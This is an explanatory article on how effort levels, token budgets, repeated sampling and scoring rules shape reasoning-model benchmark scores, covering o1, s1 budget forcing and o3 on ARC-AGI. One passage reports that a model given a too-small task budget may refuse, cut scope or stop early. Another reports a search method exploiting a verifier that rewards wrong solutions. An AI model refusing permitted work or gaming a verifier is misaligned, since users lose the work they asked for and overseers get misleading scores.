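# How reasoning effort and token budgets change AI benchmark scores

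## How reasoning models are limited, priced and scored

A large language model is a program that continues text. It handles text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It produces its output one token at a time, and each new token depends on all those before it. Companies that sell access to these models charge by the token.

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The pieces of text in those steps are called reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI's developer guide to these models, a single problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Customers cannot read OpenAI's raw reasoning tokens, but they pay for them at the same rate as output tokens. Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model, and it increases as the model generates more reasoning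 tokens.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, usually by the percentage of tasks each model gets right. Whoever runs the benchmark must first decide how much the model may write on each task.

### One question, from prompt to mark

The harness is the software that presents tasks to the model, manages its memory and collects its answers. One such harness is Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to UK AISI, an Inspect evaluation has a dataset that pairs each input with a target answer, a "solver" that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer that compares the answer with the target.

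For example, an arithmetic problem might have a target of 216. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the problem and an instruction to put the final answer on the last line. The prompt's tokens are the input tokens. The model then generates reasoning tokens, in which it may try one method, find an error and start on another, before it writes the visible answer. The reasoning and answer tokens together are the output tokens.

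Reasoning tokens often far outnumber the tokens in the visible answer. An earlier edition of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* includes a sample usage record with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. The sample record in *Steering thinking*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has 348 output tokens, of which 312 were reasoning. These records are illustrations, not measurements of typical use, but in both of them the visible answer is less than a seventh of the output the customer pays for.

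Next, the harness has to find the answer in the text. According to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, Inspect's "match" scorer looks for the target at the end of the output by default, and it can strip currency signs and thousands separators before comparing numbers. Its "pattern" scorer extracts an answer with a regular expression, a formula for matching text. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains another harness, offers a scorer that extracts a letter from A to D for multiple-choice questions.

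A model can work out the correct answer and still score zero because it put the answer in the wrong place. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* treats an answer in the wrong format as incorrect and labels an empty output separately, but by default both count as zero and stay in the denominator. A model that runs out of tokens while still reasoning therefore gets the same score as one that reaches a wrong answer.

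### Requests and hard stops

Several settings affect how many tokens a model uses on a task, and published results often mention only one or two of them. Some settings guide how much work the model does, while others end the response or the attempt even if the model has not finished.

| Setting | What it governs | Request or hard stop |
|---|---|---|
| Effort level | How much the model reasons | Request |
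| Thinking budget | Reasoning tokens in one model call | Ceiling on reasoning, mostly on older models |
| Output limit | Reasoning and answer together in one call | Hard stop |
| Context window | All the text the model can take into account at once | Hard stop |
| Total token budget | Input and output tokens over a whole attempt | Hard stop if the harness enforces it, request if only the model sees it |
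| Time limit | Duration of an attempt | Hard stop |
| Number of attempts | How often the model tries each task | Neither: the evaluator chooses it |

An effort level is a named setting (none, low, medium, high, xhigh or max, with "minimal" on some models) that influences how much a model reasons without fixing the number of tokens. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". On Claude models, the effort level also affects the visible text and the number of tool calls, such as running a command or looking something up. A high level does not guarantee long reasoning. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a page in the Inspect documentation, warns that GPT-5.6 models may produce no reasoning tokens on prompts they judge easy, even at the higher levels.

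The same effort level can also mean different amounts of thinking on different models. Anthropic tells customers that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as that level on Claude Sonnet 5, and a harness has to translate levels when two companies' scales do not match. If an evaluator leaves the setting blank, the developer's default applies. UK AISI lists the defaults as medium for GPT-6 Astra, high for Claude Opus 5, medium for its successor Claude Opus 5.5, and max for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Running these models at their default settings therefore compares some at medium with another at max. OpenAI's recent models also have a "pro" mode, which does more work on each request, and OpenAI bills the customer for all the tokens. OpenAI describes this mode as independent of effort, so "high effort" does not fully describe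 a run unless the evaluator also gives the mode.

A thinking budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may use for its internal reasoning in one call. This follows the definition in *Extended thinking* from AWS, the Amazon cloud business that resells access to Claude. Evaluators liked having a number they could report, but UK AISI notes that Anthropic and Google have both deprecated the setting in favour of effort levels, and newer Claude models reject it with an error. It now matters mainly for reading older results.

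An output limit caps the total number of tokens a model can generate in one call, including both reasoning and answer. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's largest possible limit as 128,000 tokens. When generation reaches the limit, it stops even if the response is unfinished, which is called truncation. OpenAI's system then marks the response "incomplete". Because the limit may fall in the middle of the reasoning, the customer can pay for thousands of tokens and receive no visible text. OpenAI advises developers who are new to these models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer. Anthropic warns that Claude is more likely to reach the limit at high effort and above, so an evaluator who raises the effort level should usually raise the output limit too.

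The context window is the total amount of text, input and output, that a model can consider at once. GPT-6 Astra's holds 1,050,000 tokens, which leaves 922,000 for input if the full 128,000 are reserved for output. An agentic task might approach this limit, unlike a single arithmetic problem, because the model makes many calls, using tools in between, and the harness adds each result to the history. When the history gets too long, some harnesses use compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary so that the attempt can continue.

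An output limit applies to each call separately, whereas a total token budget covers a whole agentic attempt, which may involve hundreds of calls. Evaluators can enforce a total budget through the harness or merely tell the model about it. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes the second approach, in which the model is shown a running countdown and paces itself by it, but may overshoot if it is in the middle of something. Even this advisory budget can lower a model's score. Anthropic says the model may refuse the task, cut its scope or stop early if the budget is plainly too small for the job.

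What counts towards a total also varies. In an example from Anthropic, the model checks a code repository for security problems in three calls.

1. In the first call the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and tool use.
2. The tool returns 2,800 tokens, and the model writes another 4,000.
3. The tool returns 1,200 tokens, and the model writes a final report of 6,000.

The countdown includes each of these pieces once, for a total of 19,000 tokens. But the harness resends the whole conversation with every call, so the three calls contain about 20,800 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. A budget that counts all input and output would count about 35,800 tokens for the same work, nearly twice as many. Two evaluators who each allow "a million tokens" may therefore be allowing different amounts of effort, and the difference grows as attempts get longer because each call resends more history.

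Under a limit on clock time, a model on a busy server gets fewer tokens than the same model on an idle one, a difference unrelated to its ability. Inspect can limit either clock time or "working time", which excludes periods when the harness is waiting, such as when the provider has restricted the rate of requests. In one example, UK AISI sets a working limit of 10 minutes, with 30 minutes of clock time as a backstop.

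### What a run costs

Since effort levels have no fixed size and token limits count different things, many evaluators report money as well. The basic formula is short:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Providers quote prices per million tokens. GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same rates as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 (Willison, 2026). Suppose the model answers a question of 2,000 input tokens twice, once with little reasoning and once with a lot.

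| | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 input, 3,000 output tokens | $0.02 | $0.15 | $0.17 |
| 2,000 input, 21,000 output tokens | $0.02 | $1.05 | $1.07 |

If the visible answer is 1,000 tokens long both times, the reasoning has grown from 2,000 tokens to 20,000, and the bill has risen more than sixfold. For a benchmark of 100 such questions, the totals are $17 and $107. The cost per task is the price of all tokens in a run divided by the number of tasks, here $0.17 or $1.07. This includes tokens used for wrong and truncated answers.

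Actual bills differ from the formula in ways that matter for long tasks. On OpenAI's price list for Astra, input the provider has kept from an earlier call (cached input) costs $1 per million tokens instead of $10, though storing it initially costs $12.50. A prompt of more than 272,000 tokens doubles the input rates and raises the output rate by half for the whole request. Batch processing, for customers who can wait, halves the standard rates, and fast mode doubles them. The $1.07 question would cost about $0.54 in a batch and $2.14 in fast mode, with the same tokens and presumably the same answer. Cost per task is therefore a good guide to what a user would pay, but a rougher guide to how much computation the model used. It is most informative for comparing models with the same prices, as Astra and Fable 5 had at launch, because any difference in cost then comes from the number of tokens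 and from discounts such as caching.

### One long attempt or several separate ones

An evaluator can spend extra compute on a question in two ways. Serial scaling uses it for one longer attempt, in which the model can build on its earlier steps and correct them. Parallel scaling uses it for several independent attempts. At the prices above, five short attempts at the example question cost $0.85, which is similar to the $1.07 for one long attempt. The short attempts can run at the same time and finish sooner, but each is limited to a short chain of steps, which is a handicap on problems that need a long one.

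With parallel attempts, the evaluator must also choose how to combine five answers into one score. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of solving a particular question on each attempt, and the attempts are independent.

If the score is for one attempt, the expected result is 40%. Averaging five runs of the question makes the estimate less variable but doesn't change the expected result.

In a majority vote, the harness submits the most common answer, which works better when the model's wrong answers differ from each other. If the model makes the same mistake every time it fails, the right answer needs at least three of the five votes. This happens 32% of the time, so voting gives a lower score than a single attempt. If every wrong answer is different, two correct answers are enough, which happens 66% of the time. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or letters,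 so it does not suit essays or long pieces of code.

Best of several means that the evaluator keeps the best attempt, and the score depends heavily on who picks it. If the scorer checks all five answers against the target and gives credit when any one is right, the model fails only when all five attempts fail. The chance of that is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the score, called pass@5, is 92%. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* shows that Inspect can report the same five attempts as a mean or as pass@5. In this example, the mean would be 40% and pass@5 would be 92%.

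To reach that 92%, a user who doesn't know the answer needs a way to pick out a correct attempt whenever there is one. The choice could rest on software tests, a second model, or the model's own confidence. UK AISI documents an option for OpenAI models that uses confidence. It generates several responses on the server and returns the one with the highest average log probability per token, a measure of how likely the model was to produce each token. Selection no better than chance would bring the score back to 40%. In mathematics with formal proofs, or in programming with good tests, a reliable checker may exist, and pass@5 is then close to what a user could get. For most other work, pass@5 is only an upper bound on what a user could get.

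The size of these gaps also depends on the benchmark. If a model always solves 40% of the questions and never solves the rest, then one attempt, a majority vote and pass@5 all give 40%, and the extra attempts cost money without raising the score. Repeated attempts raise a score only on questions that the model solves on some attempts but not others.

Suppose one company reports 80% for its model at max effort with a majority vote over five attempts, and another reports 75% for its model at medium effort with a single attempt. A reader cannot tell from the percentages whether the five-point difference comes from the models or from the settings. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, researchers have run the same models under different settings often enough to estimate how much of a benchmark score reflects the model and how much reflects the computation it was allowed to use.

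## OpenAI's o1 and the curve of score against thinking time

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. The company had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to improve o1's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's scores rose both with more of this training and with more time spent thinking about each question.

The evidence for the effect of thinking time was a small chart. It plotted accuracy on AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, against test-time compute, with one attempt per question. The compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal step multiplied the compute by the same factor. The points rose in a nearly straight line.

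OpenAI also gave o1's scores on the 2024 AIME exams for three ways of producing an answer.

| Method | Attempts per question | Average score out of 15 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 11.1 | 74% |
| Majority vote | 64 | 12.5 | 83% |
| Reranking with a learned scoring function | 1,000 | 13.9 | 93% |

In the text of the announcement, OpenAI reported an average of 12% for GPT-4o, its earlier model without this reasoning training, but the results table at the end lists 9.3% for a single attempt and 13.4% for a majority vote. OpenAI also said that o1 would place among the top 500 students in the United States. It based that comparison on the score of 13.9, which used 1,000 attempts per question, whereas students hand in one answer.

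The extra attempts helped much less on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A majority vote over 64 attempts raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0%. The same method raised the score of o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released that day, from 73.3% to 78.3%, marginally ahead of o1.

The chart had no numbers on its compute axis. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI was counting tokens, seconds, dollars or arithmetic operations, and OpenAI did not explain how it had varied the thinking time. It reported most of its other scores at the "maximal test-time compute setting" but did not say how much compute that was.

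### Equal gains need equal multiples of compute

A straight line on a chart of this kind has the formula

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where a is the score at one unit of compute and b is the number of points gained each time the compute grows tenfold. The numbers for o1 have to come from the spacing of the chart. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay of October 2025, read the axis as covering a factor of almost exactly 100, over which accuracy rose from roughly 20% to roughly 80%. If the cheapest run counts as one unit, a is 20 and b is 30.

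| Relative compute | Score on the line |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2.15 | 30% |
| 4.64 | 40% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 21.5 | 60% |
| 46.4 | 70% |
| 100 | 80% |

Each ten-point gain multiplies the compute by 10^(10/30), or about 2.15, and each doubling of compute adds about nine points. If the cheapest run cost $0.10 per question, going from 20% to 30% would cost an extra $0.12, while going from 70% to 80% would cost an extra $5.36, about 46 times as much. Cost grows exponentially as the score rises steadily, which is why Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that the straight line makes the gains look better than they are.

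The missing units affect a but not b, because counting in thousands of tokens instead of single tokens shifts the line sideways without changing its slope. A reader can therefore work out the slope of the o1 chart, as Ord did, but not how much compute each score took or whether a rival with the same slope reached the same scores with a tenth of the compute.

Ord finds that on benchmarks that need a lot of reasoning, it is fairly common for scores to rise from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in thinking time. He gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME as an example. Other combinations of model, method and benchmark level off below 80% or rise more slowly. UK AISI has since drawn curves for newer models with large token budgets. On some tests, longer reasoning lowers the score.

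The formula also fails at both ends, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. With a at 20 and b at 30, the line reaches 100% at about 464 units of compute and 110% at 1,000. Below about a fifth of a unit, it gives a negative score. The real curve has to flatten at the top and bottom into an S-shape, and Ord presumes that the o1 chart shows the middle of one. A straight stretch in the data therefore doesn't show how far the gains will continue. The ceiling might also be below 100%, since a model may lack the knowledge to answer some questions, and a benchmark's answer key may contain errors.

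### How repeated attempts produce a smooth curve

OpenAI did not publish the mechanism behind its chart, but applying the pass@5 rule to any number of parallel attempts, k, gives a curve with a similar shape.

1. Let p be the model's chance of solving a particular question on one attempt. Its chance of failing is 1 − p.
2. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k.
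3. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For one question, this curve rises steeply on a logarithmic axis, with most of the rise taking place as the number of attempts grows by a factor of about 30. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and almost 100% after a thousand.

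The gentle slope appears when a benchmark mixes questions of very different difficulty. Take five questions, each ten times harder than the one before.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
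| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.00005 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| **Average** | **11%** | **29%** | **49%** | **69%** | **88%** | **100%** |

The score on each question rises steeply, but at a different number of attempts for each one. The average score therefore rises steadily, by 18 to 20 points for each tenfold increase up to 10,000 attempts, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Beyond that, few unsolved questions remain, and the curve flattens as it approaches 100%.

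Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this by running Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. On each problem, the curve followed the formula above. The average success rate over all the problems improved much more slowly, and its negative logarithm shrank in proportion to k^(−β) for some constant β. This power law differs from the log-linear equation, though both can look fairly straight in the middle of a chart. The researchers proved that the power law appears only when the benchmark has enough questions with tiny values of p. Specifically, the density of questions must behave like p^(β−1) as p approaches zero.

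A benchmark's curve climbs faster when it has fewer very hard questions. If the values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1 (β = 1), the average after k attempts would be 1 − 1/(k + 1). That is 50% after one attempt, 91% after ten and 99% after a hundred, which is a much faster rise than in the five-question example. The slope of a scaling curve therefore depends partly on which questions the benchmark's designers chose, and the same model can have a steeper curve on one test than on another.

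### Recognising the right answer

The derivation assumes that something recognises a correct answer whenever the model produces one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much this assumption matters. They had models try each problem up to 10,000 times and recorded coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, coverage on 128 MATH problems rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. They then tried to pick out the correct answers without the answer key, using majority votes and reward models, which are models trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

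More of the gain from repeated attempts is real when a program can check the work. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs from real software projects, Brown and colleagues ran the projects' tests on each proposed repair. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open coding model, went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. Even a perfect checker can't help if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero. All the Pythia models they tried on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, still scored zero after 10,000 attempts per problem.

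OpenAI's announcement describes a similar case, in which the company trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, using test cases and a learned scoring function to choose which of its candidate programs to submit. Choosing 50 at random would have earned 156 on average. When OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions, the model scored 362.14, above the gold-medal threshold, without any selection beforehand, because the contest's own marking identified the good programs.

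The o1 chart shows single attempts, so the model had to settle on one answer each time, and nobody searched its output for a correct one afterwards. The shape of the line can't show how o1 achieved its gains. Forethought points out that the curves from *Large Language Monkeys*, which come from brute repetition, also look fairly straight between about 20% and 80%. Its educated guess is that o1 does better than brute force, but OpenAI's data provide little evidence either way.

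### ARC Prize and 2,048 programs per task

ARC Prize is the organisation behind ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. A day after OpenAI announced o1, ARC Prize published its own tests of the model in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It argued that once a system can use a variable amount of test-time compute, "there is no objective way to report a single benchmark score", because the score is relative to the compute allowed. It objected that OpenAI had fixed one point on the curve for the released models and had hidden that choice from developers. Later models have effort levels that let developers make some of that choice themselves.

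ARC Prize ran both released models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, in the harness it had already used for other models.

| Model | Average minutes per task | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.2 | 21.2% | 18% |
| o1-mini | 3.0 | 12.8% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 9% | 5% |

o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored equally well on the public tasks, but o1-preview took more than ten times as long. Time was the best measure of compute ARC Prize had, but it was imprecise. At 4.2 minutes each, the 400 public tasks would take 28 hours, yet ARC Prize reports that o1 took 70 hours.

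It then compared OpenAI's chart with an earlier result by Ryan Greenblatt, who had reached 43% on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o. Greenblatt had the model write 2,048 programs for each task and ran each one to see whether it reproduced the task's demonstration grids. When he varied the number of programs, accuracy followed the same log-linear pattern as o1's accuracy on AIME. GPT-4o had scored only 9% in ARC Prize's basic harness, but that run also used a different method, so the full 34-point gain can't be attributed to sampling more programs. Still, an older model with a large budget and a way to check its answers had scored twice as high as o1-preview.

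Greenblatt could do this because each ARC-AGI task includes solved demonstrations to test programs against. A program that fails on them must be wrong, and one that passes is probably right. ARC Prize said that, more generally, accuracy keeps rising with the logarithm of compute as long as the search has an outside checker that can identify the answer. It added that the compute required soon becomes absurd. It said a brute-force search with no AI could solve at least half of ARC-AGI, but beating the benchmark that way would take more than 100 million programs per task.

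ARC Prize predicted many more charts of accuracy against test-time compute. That December OpenAI's o3-preview appeared on ARC-AGI with results at two compute levels.

### Spending the same budget differently

A month before o1, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, had looked at whether it matters how a model spends a given amount of test-time compute. They used PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, and 500 test questions from MATH. Their baseline was best-of-N, in which the model writes N complete solutions and a verifier, a second model trained to judge solutions, chooses among them. They compared it with two alternatives:

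- **Search.** The verifier scores each step of a solution, and the search drops weak partial solutions and continues the promising ones.
- **Revision.** A version of the model trained to correct its own work writes a series of answers, each with the previous ones in view.

To measure difficulty, they ran the model 2,048 times on every question and sorted the questions into five groups by success rate. The best method depended on the group. On the two easiest groups, the main form of search they tested got worse as its budget grew, because it found solutions that the verifier scored highly for the wrong reasons. On the next two groups, it consistently beat best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest group, as expected when p is close to zero.

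Revision, a form of serial scaling, worked best on easy questions, where the first answer was often nearly right. A mixture of separate starts and revisions worked better on harder questions. When revising, the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next step, so Snell and colleagues chose an answer from the whole series by a vote or with the verifier instead of always taking the last one.

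Picking the best method for each difficulty group could match or beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute. With revisions, 64 samples did better than 256 from best-of-N. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison excludes the compute used to estimate each question's difficulty. That step took 2,048 samples per question, eight times the larger of those two budgets. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute or reuse those samples in solving the problem.

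They also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered without extra test-time compute, giving both the same total computation across training and use. The small model with extra thinking often did better on easy and intermediate questions, but the larger model usually did better on the hardest ones.

Later work supported the main finding but made it harder to apply. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best strategy depends on the model and the verifier as well as the difficulty of the problem. With a well-chosen strategy, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on 500 MATH problems. The fourfold saving, however, reflects the models of its time. Snell and colleagues had to train special models to revise and check answers because prompting ordinary models to do so did not work. Reasoning models do at least some of this revising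 and checking within a single attempt, so an outside procedure may save less.

### Ending or extending the reasoning

OpenAI had kept o1's methods secret, and other researchers tried to reproduce its curve in the open. The simplest attempt was s1, by Muennighoff and colleagues (2025). They took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. They then controlled its thinking with a technique called budget forcing, which has two parts, described again in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026):

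- **Ending.** When the reasoning reaches a chosen length, the harness inserts the marker that normally closes it, and the model has to answer.
- **Extending.** When the model tries to stop early, the harness removes that marker and adds the word "Wait", so that the model carries on.

With these two controls, s1's score rose with test-time compute, as o1's had. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) tested which part of the method produced the curve, using the 30 problems of AIME 2024, each worth 3.3 points.

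Most of the rise in s1's score came from ending its reasoning early. Wu capped the reasoning at lengths from 500 to 8,000 tokens and found the same rise in s1 and three other models, two of which had never been trained on long reasoning. Any model that has to answer before it finishes reasoning will do worse, and it will fail first on problems that need longer solutions. The score at full length is therefore the maximum, and the curve shows how much each cap lowers it. Such a curve can't support a claim like OpenAI's, that extra thinking let o1 reach new highs.

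Extending the reasoning did little. Wu added "Wait" to four other models once and then a second time, averaging over several runs.

| Model | No "Wait" | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| R1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% |

After the first "Wait", between 70% and 99% of answers stayed the same. The models often repeated their earlier solution, sometimes word for word. Wu tried up to seven extensions on s1 itself, and after the fourth the score went up and down as the model switched its answer to one problem back and forth. Someone who knew the answer could stop at the right moment, but that again depends on recognising a correct answer.

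The s1 team trained its successor model, s1.1, on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, instead of Gemini. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), s1.1 still uses budget forcing, combined with parallel methods such as majority voting.

*Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) tested both halves of budget forcing on Qwen3.5-4B, a newer and much smaller model. Its results on AIME 2024 and 2025 also show how much of a scaling curve can come from truncation.

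| Output limit in tokens | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 100% | 0.3% |
| 8,000 | 95% | 9.2% |
| 16,000 | 67% | 34.2% |
| 32,000 | 33% | 65.4% |
| 64,000 | 7% | 78.8% |

The two columns seem to come from separate runs and match only approximately, but accuracy stays close to the share of responses that the model finished. When Zavidnyi and colleagues forced an answer from the unfinished responses at 4,000 tokens, the AIME score rose by only 8.9 points, so the model needed the extra reasoning on most of these problems. The same step added 56.2 points on GPQA Diamond. Guessing accounts for some of that gain, since the questions are four-option multiple choice, but the model evidently had many of the answers and had not yet stated them.

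They also tried "Wait" on a copy of the model further trained with reinforcement learning, with every training response cut off at 4,000 tokens. Extending the copy's responses up to four times under a 64,000-token limit did not improve its AIME score, but added 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 on a coding benchmark. The copy rarely used much more than 4,000 tokens even when it could, and its accuracy soon stopped rising. Averaged over three training runs, it beat the original model on AIME by 34.8 points with a 4,000-token limit but lost by 30.2 points with a 64,000-token limit.

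## o3 on ARC-AGI-1 and the reporting of cost per task

ARC-AGI-1, the first version of ARC Prize's benchmark, consists of the coloured-grid puzzles on which ARC Prize tested o1. François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, published it in 2019 to test how well a system solves puzzles unlike any it has seen. Each puzzle, or task, typically has three demonstrations, each pairing an input grid with an output grid, and at least one test input for the solver to transform. The grids are up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) gives mirroring the grid horizontally and changing all the cells of one colour to another as examples of the hidden rule.

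Language models receive the grids as arrays of numbers and write their answers in the same form. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. A model that got each cell right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would still fail 59% of full 900-cell grids. The solver gets two attempts at each test input, so the benchmark's score is a form of pass@2.

People find the tasks easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the average human time at about 30 seconds per task. AI systems did badly for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 18% on the semi-private tasks in September 2024.

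ARC-AGI-1 originally had 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 200 private tasks. In 2024 ARC Prize added a semi-private set of 100 new tasks for testing commercial models, because it can't be certain that a task stays secret after sending it to a company's servers. Scores for commercial models normally refer to this set.

### Six samples and 1,024 samples

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize and OpenAI presented results for an unreleased version of o3, the successor to o1. ARC Prize later called this version o3-preview. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize had run it with 6 samples per task and again with 1,024. The scores and token totals below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Dividing the totals by the number of samples gives the average number of tokens per sample.

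| Tasks | Samples per task | Total tokens | Tokens per sample | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 33.5 million | 55,800 | 75.7% |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 55,700 | 87.5% |
| 400 public | 6 | 111 million | 46,300 | 82.8% |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 23,200 | 91.5% |

On the semi-private tasks, the average sample was the same length whether o3 generated 6 samples per task or 1,024. The extra compute therefore went into more samples rather than longer reasoning, which makes this a test of parallel scaling. Each task took 1.3 minutes with 6 samples and 13.8 minutes with 1,024, about 11 times as long for 170 times as many tokens, so many of the samples must have run in parallel. With 1,024 samples, the model wrote 57 million tokens per task. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* cites an estimate that this is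 about 43 million words, nearly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

ARC Prize lists the 6-sample run as "o3-preview (low)", where "low" refers to total compute, not effort level. In its June 2025 post *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, ARC Prize explained that OpenAI had told it to set a separate sample parameter in addition to the usual effort setting.

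ARC Prize put the difference in compute at roughly 172 times. Since log₁₀(172) is 2.24, the gain of 11.8 points works out as follows:

gain per tenfold increase = 11.8 / 2.24 ≈ 5.3 points

o3-preview gained about 1.6 points with each doubling of compute. The o1 chart, as Ord read it, rose by 30 points per tenfold increase, which is nearly six times as fast. The slopes are hard to compare because they come from different benchmarks and different ways of spending compute, and because o3-preview started much higher, with fewer unsolved tasks left. Two runs are also too few to show the shape of a curve. If the o3-preview slope stayed the same, a score of 95% would take 26 times the compute of the larger run.

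The public results are harder to interpret. The larger run used 171 times as many samples as the smaller one but only 86 times as many tokens, so its samples were about half as long on average. ARC Prize does not explain why. The score rose by 8.7 points, or 4.5 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

ARC-AGI-1 allows two attempts per test input, so OpenAI's o3-preview had to reduce its 1,024 samples to at most two answers. ARC Prize could only speculate about how. In its 2024 post, it guessed that a second model judged the candidate lines of reasoning, while in its June 2025 post, it listed o3-preview as an example of sampling followed by a vote or some other consensus. o3-preview still failed about 34 of the 400 public tasks with 1,024 samples, and ARC Prize describes these failed tasks as straightforward for people.

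Pfister and Jud argue that o3 reached its score by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations. Greenblatt's method checked candidate rules against a task's demonstrations, but most problems outside the benchmark, they say, have no demonstrations. ARC Prize rejected brute force as the explanation and held that more compute would not have brought GPT-4 to these scores. Neither side could see OpenAI's method. o3-preview solved about three-quarters of the semi-private tasks with six samples per task, and raising the number to 1,024 added 11.8 points. It is unknown how much trial and error took place within each 55,000-token sample.

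OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 tasks. This was within the rules, since the training tasks are meant for solvers to learn from. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not say how much the training had helped. A comparison between o3-preview and another company's model therefore mixes differences in ability, compute and practice on the format. The comparison between 6 and 1,024 samples avoids the practice problem because both runs used the same model.

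### Cost per task becomes part of the result

ARC Prize had already objected to single scores when it tested o1, and after the o3-preview test it made efficiency a required part of any reported result. It used cost as a first approximation of efficiency and published the total cost and the cost per task. In its June 2025 post, ARC Prize wrote that developers can "buy" extra accuracy and that a score without a cost is "marketing, not science". Reporting cost in dollars also allows comparison with people, whom ARC Prize had paid roughly $5 per task.

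The public leaderboard had a spending limit of $10,000. The 6-sample run qualified and took first place, but the 1,024-sample run was far too expensive. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* still caps each run on semi-private tasks at $10,000, an average of $100 for each of the 100 tasks in ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize uses a single run instead of an average over several, and it calculates costs from the retail price of tokens. If it leaves out one of a model's effort levels, it has to explain why.

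*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, found that only 9 of the 80 papers it covered gave both a score and a cost.

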